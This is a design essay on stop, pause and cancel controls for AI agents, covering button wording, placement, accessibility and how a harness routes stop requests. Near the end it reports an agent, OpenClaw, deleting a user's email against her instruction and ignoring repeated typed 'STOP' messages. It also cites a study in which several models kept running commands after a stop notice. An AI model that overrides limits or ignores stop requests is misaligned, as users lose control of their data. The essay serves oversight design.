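The Index is based on public documents and some demonstrations, not on tests of how the agents behave, so it may omit a Stop button that exists or list one that doesn't work. Staufer and colleagues invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Products also change quickly, so anyone buying an agent should check its current documentation. Questions based on the four promises, such as what happens to an email that is being sent when the agent is stopped, are more useful to ask a supplier than "Can I stop it?", which is too broad.

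### One button or several

The best argument for a single button comes from ISO's emergency stop standard, which says that stopping must take one human action and that people must not have to think about the effects before they press. A person who sees the wrong email going out is in a similar position. If Stop, Pause and Cancel sit side by side, they have to remember which one keeps the archived newsletters before they can press anything. Each extra control also adds behavior that the software has to get right. Pause, for example, needs its own tests to check that no other actions continue, because a Pause that lets them continue is worse than no Pause.

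The argument for several controls is that many interruptions aren't emergencies. In the coding logs, many people interrupted only to add a fact or take the next step themselves. Herrmann argues that an intervention should normally leave the system able to resume, unlike an emergency stop, which ends the process. If people have to end the task to fix a detail, some will put up with the mistake.

None of these works compared people using one button with people using several, so the choice has to be based on reasoning. Much of the conflict disappears if people can make some of the decisions later. Stop and Pause both keep the AI from starting anything new, and for many tasks they differ only in what happens afterward. The inbox assistant can show one Stop button and a message box while it runs. Once it has halted, the person has time to read, and the screen can offer to continue with the remaining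 160 newsletters, leave everything as it is or return the 140 archived ones to the inbox. The assistant should not continue until the person chooses.

A separate Pause button is worth adding when the system must handle the current action differently to stop quickly than to stop in a way that lets the work resume. For example, a long calculation might need ten seconds to save its progress, while killing it would lose an hour of work. Take over needs its own button wherever the person and the agent share a screen, because someone who wants to type in a password doesn't want to end the task. Cancel rarely needs to be on the screen while an agent is working, because an undo option offered after the agent stops can list exactly which changes will be reversed and which can't be.

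## Writing labels that say what will happen

People who want to halt an AI rarely look up what its buttons do and instead rely on the word or symbol they see. Microsoft's *Windows 7 Dialog Boxes (Design basics)* recommends button text that people can understand without reading the rest of the window, and notes that people are more likely to read control labels than any other text.

### What platforms mean by Cancel, Stop and Pause

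Under Microsoft's guide for Windows 7, the button in a progress window should read "Cancel" if pressing it puts everything back as it was, and "Stop" if it leaves partly finished work. If the operation can't be undone after a certain point, the label can change from "Cancel" to "Stop" while it runs. Microsoft has not updated the guide but says that much of it still applies in principle.

GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers, makes the same distinction. Its guidelines, *Allowing Interruptions*, add that Cancel should end the command immediately, and that people should be able to stop a command even if the software can't undo its effects. The convention is more than 20 years old. In *New Progress Dialog Behaviour*, Benson (2002) agreed with another developer that "Cancel" was the wrong word for a button that just stops a file transfer partway. In *Word-a-Day*, McCance (2008) gave GNOME's documentation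 writers similar definitions of both words.

Apple is more concerned with lost work. Its *Progress indicators* recommends a Cancel button if people can interrupt a process without negative side effects. If interrupting might cause some, such as losing the part of a file already downloaded, Apple suggests offering Pause as well. Microsoft would treat deleting half a download as a clean cancellation, because the computer ends up as it was before. Cancelling the inbox assistant could cause both problems, throwing away the archiving while leaving five replies in other people's mailboxes.

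Apple's progress guidance has no separate word for stopping a process and keeping the partial result. In Apple's developer documentation, *cancel* describes a button that implies the loss of progress, and *WKAlertActionStyle.cancel*, which covers Apple Watch alerts, describes a button that ends the operation without making changes. Neither description fits an assistant that has already sent an email.

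Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, sorts what people say into "intents", the kinds of request that an app can respond to. Amazon's *Tips for Using Built-in Intents for Your Skill* requires every Alexa app to include separate Stop and Cancel intents. Stop lets people exit the app, while Cancel can end the app or keep it open, depending on the design. Amazon also offers Pause and Resume intents for an action in progress.

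Apps don't always preserve these differences. The sample code in Amazon's *Implement the Built-in Intents* uses the same code to answer both Stop and Cancel with "Goodbye". In the workplace chat service described in ServiceNow's *Supported Alexa intents*, "pause", "stop" and "cancel" all end the conversation. Someone used to products like these has little reason to expect "Stop" and "Cancel" to have different effects on 140 archived newsletters.

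The software consultancy SSW recommends the opposite of Microsoft's rule. Its *Long Process* advises designers to write "Cancel" because "Stop" might also mean "Pause". At least one team has made that mistake. According to *Is there a way to disable "Stop Run" button* (Patil, 2015), the team thought a testing tool's "Stop Run" button paused test runs, but it permanently ended them. The button that paused them was labelled "Close". The tool displayed a warning before ending a run, but Paul Chu, who answered Patil's question, wondered whether people were clicking OK without reading it.

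SSW offers no test of its claim, and Microsoft and Apple give their rules as design advice without reporting how many people understood the words. The choice therefore rests on convention and on which misunderstanding does more harm. Someone who mistakes "Stop" for a pause will expect to continue, which the software can usually allow. It is more harmful to mistake "Cancel" for an undo, because the user may believe that the assistant has withdrawn five replies and never write to correct them. "Stop" is therefore safer for most agents. If a stop is final, as in Patil's tool, "End run permanently" would be clearer.

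### Wording the inbox control

Seventy seconds into the inbox task, "Cancel" would be a false label because five replies have already gone out. "Stop" is accurate, but people can't tell from it what happens to the finished work. Designers can explain this in a line beside the button: "Finished work stays. A reply already on its way may still arrive."

The second sentence covers the unconfirmed sixth reply. Without that sentence, people might assume that no more mail can go out once they press the button. The line shouldn't include the number of archived newsletters, because a figure that changes twice a second is hard to read.

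*Stop Current Operation*, a help page from the software company SourceGear, explains that Stop does not undo anything the procedure has already done. An agent's users need this information next to the button, since few will open a help page while the agent is sending the wrong emails.

Microsoft's idea of changing the label from Cancel to Stop partway through would be accurate here but awkward. The label would have to change before the first reply's commit point. If it changed only when the mail server confirmed the reply, "Cancel" would stay on the screen after the assistant could no longer withdraw the reply. The first reply may go out within seconds, so someone could read "Cancel", move the pointer and press "Stop". Changing the label makes more sense when a task has a long reversible stage, such as filling a shopping basket for ten minutes before paying. For the inbox, it is simpler to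 show Stop from the start.

The word on the button can also add to the engineering work. In *Plan*, the developer marcus_johansson proposed a Cancel button for the AI chatbot in Drupal, a system for building websites, and noted that the software would also need a way to reverse changes made by agents. At the time, it did so only in a few cases, such as after errors. A Stop label would not imply that changes would be reversed, although people might still want that.

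Microsoft's *User Interface Text* recommends writing interface text early because problems with it often reveal problems with the design. If a team can't agree on a true sentence about what Stop does to a half-sent email, it probably hasn't decided how the software should behave.

Even a well-chosen label is false if the software doesn't respond when someone clicks it. According to Microsoft's *IProgressDialog::HasUserCancelled method (shlobj_core.h)*, Windows does not send the program a message when someone clicks Cancel in its standard progress window, so the program has to keep checking for the click. If the programmer leaves out that check, the work continues after the user clicks Cancel.

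### Better labels for other tasks

A label should be true whenever someone could press it. The better labels below follow that rule, but they still need testing with users.

| Situation | Poor label | Better label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is writing an answer | Cancel | Stop writing | The text already on the screen stays |
| An agent is editing files | Abort | Stop editing, with the line "Edits so far stay" | "Abort" leaves people guessing whether the files will change back |
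| An agent has stopped after editing files | Revert | Undo edits to 4 files | People can see how much will change |
| An agent asks before buying something | Cancel | Don't buy | "Cancel" could end the whole shopping task or only this purchase |
| A shop has accepted the order | Cancel order | Ask shop to cancel | The shop may refuse |
| A weekly report is running | Stop | Stop this run | Next week's report will still run |
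| Someone no longer wants the weekly report | Remove | Turn off weekly report | "Remove" could mean deleting old reports |
| A long calculation can't save its place | Pause | Stop and lose progress | Continuing would mean starting again |
| A person and an agent share a browser | Override | Take over browser | People know what they will control |
| A window shows a running task | Close | Hide and keep running | The task continues without the window |

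"Cancel" is especially confusing when the agent's job is to cancel something. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, imagines a travel assistant that responds to a disrupted trip by proposing to cancel one flight, book another and email the new itinerary. A "Cancel" button under that plan could mean "drop the plan" or "cancel the flight". Yocco instead labels the buttons "Proceed with this Plan", "Edit Plan" and "Handle it Myself".

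"Handle it Myself" is a good label for a takeover because it makes clear who will act next. None of the three buttons suits a traveller who wants to leave the bookings alone for now, but a fourth, "Do nothing", would. Yocco recommends the three labels but reports no test of their wording in the article.

Some labels also need to show a time limit. Yocco recommends showing how long people can still undo an action, for example "Undo available for 15 minutes". If the label doesn't show the limit, someone might leave a non-refundable booking in place, intending to undo it later, and come back too late.

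### Labels that people misread

#### Cancel inside a question about cancelling

In an example from Dim Sum Thinking's *Cancel means cancel* (2011), someone writing a tweet presses Cancel, and a second window opens with its own Cancel button. Pressing that button only closes the second window, so the person has to press "Discard" to abandon the tweet. Dim Sum Thinking suggests renaming the original button "Don't Tweet", "Discard" or "Don't Send", but concedes that there is no obvious solution.

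Business software has the same problem. To end a task in a VMware cloud-management product, people click a Cancel icon and then press OK to confirm in a window titled "Cancel Task". In the statistics program described in TIBCO's *Progress Bar*, clicking Cancel brings up a question about whether to interrupt the work, and pressing No resumes it.

Microsoft recommends using a specific answer wherever "Cancel" is ambiguous. For instance, when a web page tries to install an add-on, the button for refusing should read "Don't run". If an agent has to ask the user to confirm a stop, "Stop task" and "Keep going" are clearer than "OK" and "Cancel".

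It is usually better for a stop button to act without asking for confirmation. Microsoft advises against confirming a button press unless the action could be catastrophic, is clearly inconsistent with the person's other actions, or could lose a lot of data, time or effort. Stopping the inbox assistant loses very little if the person can continue afterwards. A confirmation question would also give the assistant more time to act. If the archiving continues while someone spends five seconds reading the question, the assistant archives another ten newsletters.

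Apple suggests showing an alert when cancelling would lose progress. While the alert is open, the software should pause the work if it can do so safely.

#### Pause that can't resume

ServiceNow's "pause" ends the conversation, so "End chat" would describe the result better.

Microsoft recommends offering Pause for operations that take more than several minutes and get in the way of other work. GNOME's *Progress Windows* suggests it for hazardous or costly operations and for those that put a heavy load on a limited resource for more than ten seconds. It also suggests adding "(Paused)" to the line that describes the current operation.

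Some paused tasks can be resumed only for a limited time. If a shop holds a basket for ten minutes, the label "Pause" is misleading after that. "Pause for up to 10 minutes" would tell people when they need to come back.

#### Stop that only hides the output

"Stop" is accurate enough for a chat answer, even if the server keeps computing the rest. But the label is false on a button that only hides an agent while it keeps sending mail. That button should read "Hide" or "Run in background", and a separate "Stop" button should stop the agent.

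If the software can't interrupt the work, the button should make that obvious. Pixyz, which makes software for preparing 3D models, greys out the STOP button when interruption is impossible, for example while importing a file. A greyed-out button is better than one that appears to work but doesn't, though people may not know why it is grey. Microsoft recommends greying out a control only if people can easily work out the reason, so an agent should display a short explanation, such as "Can't stop during payment". Designing the work so that people can always stop it would be better still.

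#### Close or Back taken for Stop

Software company Guidewire's *Common actions* design rules tell designers not to use "Close" and "Cancel" interchangeably. IBM's *Common actions*, from an older version of its Carbon Design System, also separates them, using "Cancel" to stop the current action and close the item on the screen, and "Close" to close a page, window or menu.

Someone who closes the inbox assistant's window could reasonably expect it to cancel, continue or pause its work, depending on what they've learned from other products. According to Garmin's *Progress Bars*, going back on a Garmin watch should let people cancel an action. In Windows, a file copy can continue after someone closes the window they started it from. In Patil's testing tool, Close meant pause.

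The safest response is to show what is still happening after someone closes the window. A small notice could read "Still tidying your inbox", with a Stop button next to it. FAA's *Action definitions*, from an American aviation standard, calls for a confirmation when closing a window would lose data. A similar confirmation makes sense when closing the window would leave an agent sending mail, provided the buttons have specific labels, "Keep running" and "Stop task".

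### A square or a word

Many chat products use a square for Stop, the same symbol as on tape recorders and media players. It takes up little space and needs no translation. SAP notes in its design guidance for iPhone and iPad apps that a stop icon is frequently used to end a process. This is evidence that designers use the symbol, but not that users understand it. Without a test comparing the square with the word on an agent's screen, designers have to choose based on how much each can express.

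A square stop icon doesn't show what happens to finished work. This hardly matters on a music player, because stopping a song leaves nothing to clean up. Stopping a chat answer leaves almost nothing, so the square alone is probably enough there too. For an agent that changes things, the button should include the word "Stop", with a line beside it about what happens to finished work. The button can keep the square so people can find it quickly.

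Designers should explain what a button will do in a separate line of text, because the button's own text may not appear on every platform. 4D's *Progress SET BUTTON TITLE* describes a Stop button that programmers can rename on Windows but that has no title on a Mac. If a designer renames it "Stop and keep imported records", Mac users won't know from the button that the imported records will be kept.

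### Labels that people hear or say

A screen reader reads out a control's accessible name, which is text that the programmer attaches to the control and that may not appear on screen. If a square stop button has no accessible name, a blind user may hear only "button". Microsoft's *Windows Interface Components* recommends a label that makes sense on its own, whether read or heard, but also one that is as short as possible, ideally a single word.

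An agent's controls can meet both aims by showing "Stop" on the screen and using "Stop tidying inbox" as the accessible name. The longer name helps when several tasks are running, because three buttons all named "Stop" are hard to tell apart. It should include the visible word, since people who control a computer by voice usually say what they see. The programmer should also attach the line about finished work to the button as a description, so that screen-reader users can hear it before they press the button.

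Many chatbots turn the Send button into Stop while an answer is arriving, and marcus_johansson proposed the same for Drupal. The button's accessible name has to change at the same time as its icon. Otherwise, a screen-reader user may hear "Send" on a button that now stops the answer.

Spoken commands need a list of the words people use. ServiceNow's list for Stop includes "stop", "off" and "shut up". AWS's *AMAZON.CancelIntent*, which covers Amazon's tool for building chatbots, lists "cancel", "never mind" and "forget it", and suggests that the software can clear the details it has collected before ending the conversation. Clearing those details works for an unfinished form, but if someone says "forget it" after the inbox assistant has sent five replies, the assistant can only stop and tell them that the replies have already been sent.

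Small differences in wording can also keep a voice command from working. Amazon's guidance, last updated in November 2023, says most built-in intents respond only to phrases that match exactly. Alexa recognises "stop" and "stop this", but may miss "stop the quiz" unless the developer adds it, and even an extra "please" can prevent a match. The guidance also advises against adding "cancel" to the Stop intent, because Alexa may then send the request to the wrong intent.

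Phrases that a developer adds can also fail when people need them. If someone starts a radio station through an Alexa app, the app closes once the audio is playing, so "Stop playing good morning radio" fails even if the developer has added it. Alexa's standard phrases still work. An agent's designer should therefore test spoken commands while the agent is working, and keep a button in case the software doesn't recognise the words.

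### Labels in other languages

Translating a label can change what users expect the button to do. French software commonly uses *Annuler* for both "Cancel" and "Undo", so a French user has even more reason to expect the button to bring the newsletters back. The usual German word for "Cancel", *Abbrechen*, literally means "break off", which is closer to "Stop". A translator who receives only the word "Cancel" can't tell whether the button undoes anything.

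A note describing the result helps a translator more than the English word alone. For the inbox, it could read: "Ends the task. Keeps finished work. Does not undo anything." The translator can then choose the word that local users would expect to have that effect. Labels with numbers need a note too, because the noun in "Undo edits to 4 files" may take a different form for one, four or five files.

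Each language needs its own list of spoken phrases rather than a word-for-word translation of the English list. Amazon provides most of its built-in intents for every country where it sells Alexa apps, which gives developers a starting point. Any phrases they add must follow the local rules for accents and apostrophes, because a misspelt phrase may never match what the person says.

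## Putting the control within reach

An accurate label doesn't help someone who can't reach the button in time. The AI keeps working while the person looks for the button, so designers can measure how far away a control is by the number of actions the AI takes before the person reaches it, as well as in seconds.

### What distance costs

The cost is the agent's speed multiplied by the time the person needs to reach the control. The inbox assistant archives two newsletters a second. Someone watching the screen might press Stop one second after deciding to, which costs two newsletters. Someone who has to pick up a locked phone might need eight seconds:

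| Step | Seconds | Newsletters archived meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the phone | 2 | 4 |
| Open the app | 2 | 4 |
| Find the task | 3 | 6 |
| Press Stop | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

These times are assumptions, and a team should replace them by timing its own users.

The replies matter more than the newsletters, which the user can move back to the inbox afterwards. The assistant sent six replies in the first 70 seconds, about one every 12 seconds. At that rate, the chance that another reply goes out is about 1 in 12 with a one-second delay in stopping it, and about 2 in 3 with an eight-second delay.

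Distance also limits how well a sending delay protects people. If the product waits five seconds before sending each email, a person at the desk can stop a bad one, but a person who has to reach for a phone can't. The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice the mistake and then reach Stop by the slowest route they are likely to use.

### Keeping Stop on the screen

The stop button should be visible whenever the AI is generating or acting, stay in one place, and take effect after one press, with no confirmation prompt. Products can fail to meet these requirements for technical reasons that users never see.

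Slack, the workplace chat service, lets other companies run agents inside it. In August 2026, Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* announced "agent sessions", which give each conversation with an agent a status, a title and a stop button. As Slack's *Agent sessions* explains, the outside company's app sets the status to "processing" when it starts work, and Slack then displays "Working...". Slack adds the stop button only if the app has subscribed to the event that reports a press. Otherwise Slack has no way to send the app the stop request, and the user sees a loading indicator that does nothing when clicked.

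The person then has to watch an agent they can't stop. Slack warns the developer when an unsubscribed app sets its status, but the warning helps only if someone reads it. A stricter platform could block agents that can't receive a stop request.

When a user presses the stop button, Slack halts any text still streaming into the conversation. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the app should then stop its other work, clean up, confirm to the user that it has stopped and change the status itself.

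The stop button can also disappear during a long task. After an hour, Slack changes the agent's status from "processing" to "active" (ready for another prompt) and removes the button, even if the agent is still working. An app can prevent this by setting the status to "processing" again before the hour is up. The timeout is useful because it clears the button if the app crashes and never reports that it has finished.

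The stop button also often disappears when an agent asks a question. In Slack, an agent that needs input sets the status to "suspended", which has no stop button. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a February 2026 thread on ServiceNow's forum, a customer testing an agent found that an "End Flow" button was sometimes replaced by an arrow. The customer could not cancel the test while the agent was asking for more information. Other work may continue while a question is open, so an app should keep the stop button until all of that work has halted.

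The button should also stay still as text arrives. If it sits at the end of the latest message, each new line pushes it further down the screen. Replit, an online coding service, instead puts Stop in a status bar, apart from the box where people type, according to its *Message Queue* documentation.

### When the message box is blocked

People often type their objections, but the message box may not work while the agent is busy. Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu reported this problem with Antigravity, Google's coding program, in *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*. The agent was running a command, and the user could find no working Stop button. When the user typed a request to stop, Antigravity held the message and displayed "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The user had to wait for the command to finish or time out before giving another instruction.

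A reply on Google's forum advised closing and restarting the whole application. If the agent was still stuck, the reply said to wait for a 30-second timeout, or longer if the user had set their own limits. At its usual speed, the inbox assistant would get through another 60 newsletters in 30 seconds. A restart also ends any other work in the application.

This is one user's account, and the reply treated the failed interruption as a fault, not intended behavior. It still shows why Stop needs a route to the harness separate from the queue for ordinary messages, so that the button keeps working when the message box fails.

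A typed command is a weak substitute for that button, partly because different harnesses treat the word "stop" differently. Some people still want one. In *Custom "Safe Word" Definition in Agent Mode*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor asked for a word that would halt the agent immediately, because many buttons can make it hard to stop quickly. A reply said there should always be a stop button near the message box. If people still can't find it in a hurry, the surrounding controls may need to be less prominent.

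### One button for Send and Stop

A single button for Send and Stop saves space, and it caused little trouble when people had to wait for one answer before sending another message. Now that agents accept corrections and queued messages, a person may need both functions at once.

*Message typing while running breaks UI*, a user's report about a December 2025 version of Cursor, describes a Stop button that changed to Send when the user typed a single letter while the agent was working. The user could then no longer stop the agent. The same user said that Antigravity kept its Stop button in place and let people queue a message by pressing Enter. This is consistent with the complaint about Antigravity, since a well-placed button can still fail to work.

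In *Can not cancel the current request*, Konkov described being unable to stop Cursor after going back to an earlier message. A reply explained that Konkov seemed to be editing that message, and that people can send but not stop while editing.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, replaces Send with a menu while the agent is working. People can queue the message, steer the agent with it, or stop the current request and send it immediately. The menu makes the choice clear, but the default is steering, and a steering message waits for the current tool to finish. In the inbox example, that means waiting for all the archiving.

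#### Pressing twice or too late

When a button changes function, people who press it twice or a moment late can also trigger the wrong action. *Accept / Stop shouldn't be in the same place* describes how Cursor put Accept, which keeps the AI's edits, in the same place as Stop. A double-click accepted the edits and then stopped the agent.

In *Stop button under the accept button*, a Cursor user went to press Stop just as it changed to "Reject all", and discarded the agent's edits. Another user said a fix would save many people hours of restoring files they had rejected by accident.

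Keys can cause the same problem. According to *Pending chat message buttons are no longer working*, Cursor prompted users to press Enter to send a waiting message immediately. But if the agent was also waiting for permission to run a command, the first press approved the command, even if the message said not to run it, and the user had to press Enter again to interrupt it.

*Pressing STOP during a conversation also presses SEND?* reports that pressing Stop in ChatGPT sometimes sent the unfinished message in the box. The user denied double-clicking, but a single complaint can't establish the cause. A control that starts new work when someone tries to end it is worse than having no shortcut.

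#### What browsers did

In a 2005 discussion on GNOME's bug tracker, browser developers considered merging the Stop and Reload buttons. Reinout van Schouwen objected that the merged button could change just before a click, so that someone trying to stop a page would reload it. Van Schouwen also thought that a button with a changing function was bad for accessibility.

catdogbeloved, in *Merge Reload and Stop buttons when they are adjacent*, asked for a combined button in Firefox. One trial version kept a greyed-out Stop in place for 500 milliseconds after the page had loaded, so that a late click did nothing. A commenter thought this was too short. Once people have decided to press Stop, the commenter argued, they don't notice any change until they have finished moving and clicking. The delay should cover that whole movement, and might need to be 1,000 milliseconds. After a few accidental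 reloads, people would start checking the button before every click.

Firefox adopted the combined Stop and Reload button, but limi, in *Stop button shouldn't be ghosted*, complained that the lingering Stop made pages seem slower to load. The developers then changed the button to Reload immediately but disabled it for 650 milliseconds. A commenter who explained Chrome's design objected that greying out Reload is misleading because it still works from the keyboard, and that someone aiming for Stop might think they had reloaded the page.

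Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, kept the greyed-out Stop. In Chromium's *reload_button.cc* (2013), still present in version 138, the delay lasts 1,350 milliseconds if the mouse is over the button. If the mouse is elsewhere, or moves away, the button changes at once. After a click on Reload, the code also waits until the time for a double-click has passed before changing the button to Stop.

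These protections have gaps. In Chromium's code, clicking Stop immediately turns the button into Reload, so a double-click on Stop will stop the page and then reload it. In *Disabling cosmeticAnimations also changes stop/reload button behaviour*, eda found that turning off decorative animations in Firefox also removed the protective delay. Some people turn off animations because movement distracts them or makes them feel ill, and they still need protection from accidental clicks.

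Accidentally reloading a web page usually wastes a few seconds. A similar slip with an agent could approve a command or discard hours of edits, so separate buttons are worth the space. Send should go in the message box, and Stop should go beside the task's status. When the task ends, the space where Stop was should stay empty or say "Finished". If Continue, Undo or Reject appears there, a late or repeated press of Stop will trigger it.

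People also press again when nothing seems to happen. In a bug report to Kagi, a search company with an AI assistant, a user said that Stop sometimes had no visible effect for a few seconds and that each extra press sent another request. The harness should make repeated presses harmless by treating them as one request to stop.

### Stopping from the keyboard

Escape is a sensible key for Stop because browsers already use it to abort a page load. But it also closes menus and dialogs, and in software for typing Japanese or Chinese it can discard characters still being composed. Someone who presses Escape to stop an agent may close a menu instead and not notice that the agent is still running.

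One workable rule is that Escape closes whatever is open on top, and stops the agent only when nothing else is open. A separate key combination can stop the agent from anywhere in the program. The screen should show that combination beside the Stop button, since people are unlikely to guess it.

Designers should also check what happens when someone presses the key very early. In *The Reload button can get unclickable if a page load is interrupted*, itiel_yn8 reported that pressing Escape just after opening a Firefox tab could leave Reload unusable, even from the keyboard. An agent could have a similar fault if someone presses Stop before the harness sends its first request to the model.

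The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes web accessibility rules at three levels, from A, the most basic, to AAA, the strictest. Its *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* says that people must be able to do everything from a keyboard, except tasks such as freehand painting that depend on the path of a movement. The rule also forbids requiring specific keystroke timings, such as several quick presses or holding a key down. Pressing Escape twice quickly therefore can't be the only way to stop an agent from the keyboard. A Stop button that people can reach with Tab and press with Enter or Space would be enough.

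The rule also helps people who use speech software, devices controlled by sipping and puffing, or scanning software, because all of these can imitate a keyboard. Scanning software typically highlights one control after another until the person selects one, so a control late in the order delays its users more than other people. If the highlight moves once a second and Stop is the fifteenth control, they wait 15 seconds while the inbox assistant archives 30 newsletters. The page could pass W3C's rule and still be hard to use. Putting Stop near the start of the order reduces the wait.

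A single letter is a poor choice for a stop key. People can trigger one by accident, especially if they use speech input, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)*. If a product uses a lone letter, number or symbol as a shortcut, W3C's rule requires that people can turn it off or change it, or that it works only when they have selected the relevant control. The rule doesn't restrict Escape, because it isn't a letter, number or symbol.

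### Making the button easy to press

W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* sets a level AA minimum target size of 24 by 24 CSS pixels. A CSS pixel is a unit meant to look about the same size on different screens. A smaller button can pass if it has enough space around it, as in a row of 20-pixel buttons with 4-pixel gaps.

Even if Send and Stop both meet that minimum, someone on a bus or with a hand tremor could easily press the wrong one when they are side by side. For important controls, W3C suggests the stricter size in *Understanding SC 2.5.5 Target Size (Level AAA)*, which is 44 by 44 CSS pixels, more than three times the area. Stop is important enough to use this size. The icon can stay small if the area that responds to a press is larger.

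Designers also have to decide whether Stop acts when the person presses down or when they let go. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.2 Pointer Cancellation (Level A)* aims to reduce accidental presses, and the simplest way to comply is to act only when the person lets go, so that someone who has touched the wrong control can slide off it first. Acting on the press would save a fraction of a second, which is less time than the inbox assistant takes to process one newsletter.

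#### Moving and updating displays

Progress displays can distract people and cause problems for screen readers. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)*, when content starts automatically and appears beside other content, people must be able to pause, stop or hide it if it moves, blinks or scrolls for more than five seconds. The same applies if it updates by itself, however briefly, although the designer can instead let people control how often it updates. Movement or updates that are essential to the activity are exempt.

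"Automatically" broadly means without the user directly starting it. The rule probably covers a progress panel that opens by itself for a scheduled inbox tidy-up, but not an answer that appears after someone presses Send.

This rule covers only what people see. A button that freezes the newsletter count while the archiving continues would comply, and might help someone who finds the changing numbers distracting. But if the button is labeled "Pause", people will think they have paused the assistant, so "Pause updates" is a clearer label. When the person resumes the display, it should jump to the current count, as W3C recommends for information about live events.

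### Phones and remote sessions

In the phone example, opening the app and finding the task take five of the eight seconds. A notification with its own Stop button could remove both steps if it stays on the phone while the agent is working. The person would need only three seconds to unlock the phone and press the button, reducing the number of newsletters affected from 16 to six.

The notification could also let people stop the task without unlocking the phone. If a stranger presses Stop, the finished work stays and the owner can continue the task later. Continuing the task or approving an action should still require unlocking, because a stranger could do more harm with either.

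Notifications often arrive only when an agent has finished or needs an answer. VS Code, for instance, can alert people to both events while they are using another program, and selecting the alert opens the conversation. This helps people return to a waiting agent, but someone who remembers a mistake while the agent is still working has no alert to select.

Remote sessions can be even harder to reach because the work runs on another computer. *Ability to cancel a flow session*, from the software development service GitLab, describes how users could stop a remote agent session only by shutting down the whole pipeline, the set of automated jobs in which the agent was running. This option was hard to find, and the deliberate shutdown could later look like a failure.

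The proposed "Cancel session" button at the bottom of the session's details tab would be an improvement, but people would still have to find the session, open the tab and scroll down. A Stop button beside each running session in the main list would be quicker, and people could use it from a phone or another computer.

### Speaking to stop

A spoken "stop" can be quicker than any button, especially for someone whose hands are full, but the microphone has to stay on while the agent works. VS Code's experimental Voice Mode listens for follow-up requests and reads the agent's answers aloud. Software like this should check for "stop" before treating speech as an ordinary message, because otherwise the command could be queued.

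When someone talks over a voice assistant, their intent is harder to interpret. A person who speaks while the assistant is reading out a list of newsletters may want silence, may be correcting it, or may be talking to someone else in the room. The assistant can reasonably go quiet immediately in all three cases, since the person can ask to hear the list again.

Halting the task every time someone interrupts a voice assistant would be a nuisance, because a cough or a conversation could stop the work. But if someone says "stop" and the voice goes quiet, they will probably assume that the assistant has also stopped its task, such as sending email, so it is safer for "stop" to end both the speech and the task. After any other interruption, the assistant can listen for a correction and briefly mention that the task is still running.

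The microphone may also pick up the assistant's own voice reading an email that contains the word "stop". Software can filter out much of that sound, though less reliably in a noisy room. A missed stop may let another email go out, so designers can accept some false stops if the person can easily continue. A button is still necessary for noisy places and for people who can't speak.

### When the window is closed

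After a background task's window closes, its Stop button could move to the computer's menu bar or taskbar, or to a list of running tasks that appears on every page of the app. When someone reopens the conversation, Stop should appear before the history loads. If a long conversation takes five seconds to load, the inbox assistant could archive another ten newsletters before the person can stop it.

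Another option is to limit what can start while nobody is connected. Replit's agent works through queued messages only while the person has the project open on a computer or phone. This would frustrate someone who queued several jobs to run overnight. When a person closes the window with messages still waiting, a product could prompt them to choose whether to run those messages while they're away, and send none until they answer.

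## Making the stop reach everything that is running

When a user asks to stop, a harness can end the work itself, or it can pass the request to the model as text and wait for the model to stop. Relying on the model is risky because it may miss the request, or mention it and keep working.

### Why asking the model is not enough

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, a user, Summer Yue, described how it had started deleting her email when she had only her phone with her. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

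Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. According to Yue, compaction lost her instruction. OpenClaw then began trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

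At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Between 6:00 and 6:03, the hypothetical inbox assistant would have archived all 300 newsletters and sent all 12 replies.

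The screenshot doesn't show whether OpenClaw held her messages in a queue or delivered them to a model that continued anyway. In either case, the harness should recognise a stop request before doing anything else with it, and end the run without calling the model.

Like her stop messages, Yue's original restriction was fragile because it existed only as text in the conversation. One of Joshi's rules is that a harness should keep a person's typed messages word for word when it summarizes a conversation, up to a size limit. Doing so might have preserved the instruction. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer, because a summary can't remove a limit that the mail service enforces.

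#### Tests of whether models stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents stop when asked. Each agent had the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then writing a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

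GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, did not stop in any of the 40 runs. The agents ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. When the stop notice was in the command output, none of the 20 final reports mentioned it. When it was more prominent, as a message in the conversation, all 20 did, but the agents had already finished the work.

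With the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini mentioned the notice in 19 runs, so in at least three it did so without stopping.

Munirathinam also tried six models on a simulated task, including the more recent Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five stopped in only eight of their 100 runs combined, and none stopped in more than five of its 20. Models released since then may respond better, but the results vary so much between models that a product could lose a working stop just by switching models.

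In another 120 runs on the same task, the harness scanned every tool result for the notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. All 120 runs stopped. As Munirathinam points out, this follows from the design, because the model cannot continue once the loop ends. The runs are still a useful engineering check, since no further tool calls ran and the harness didn't wrongly end any of the 60 runs that had no notice.

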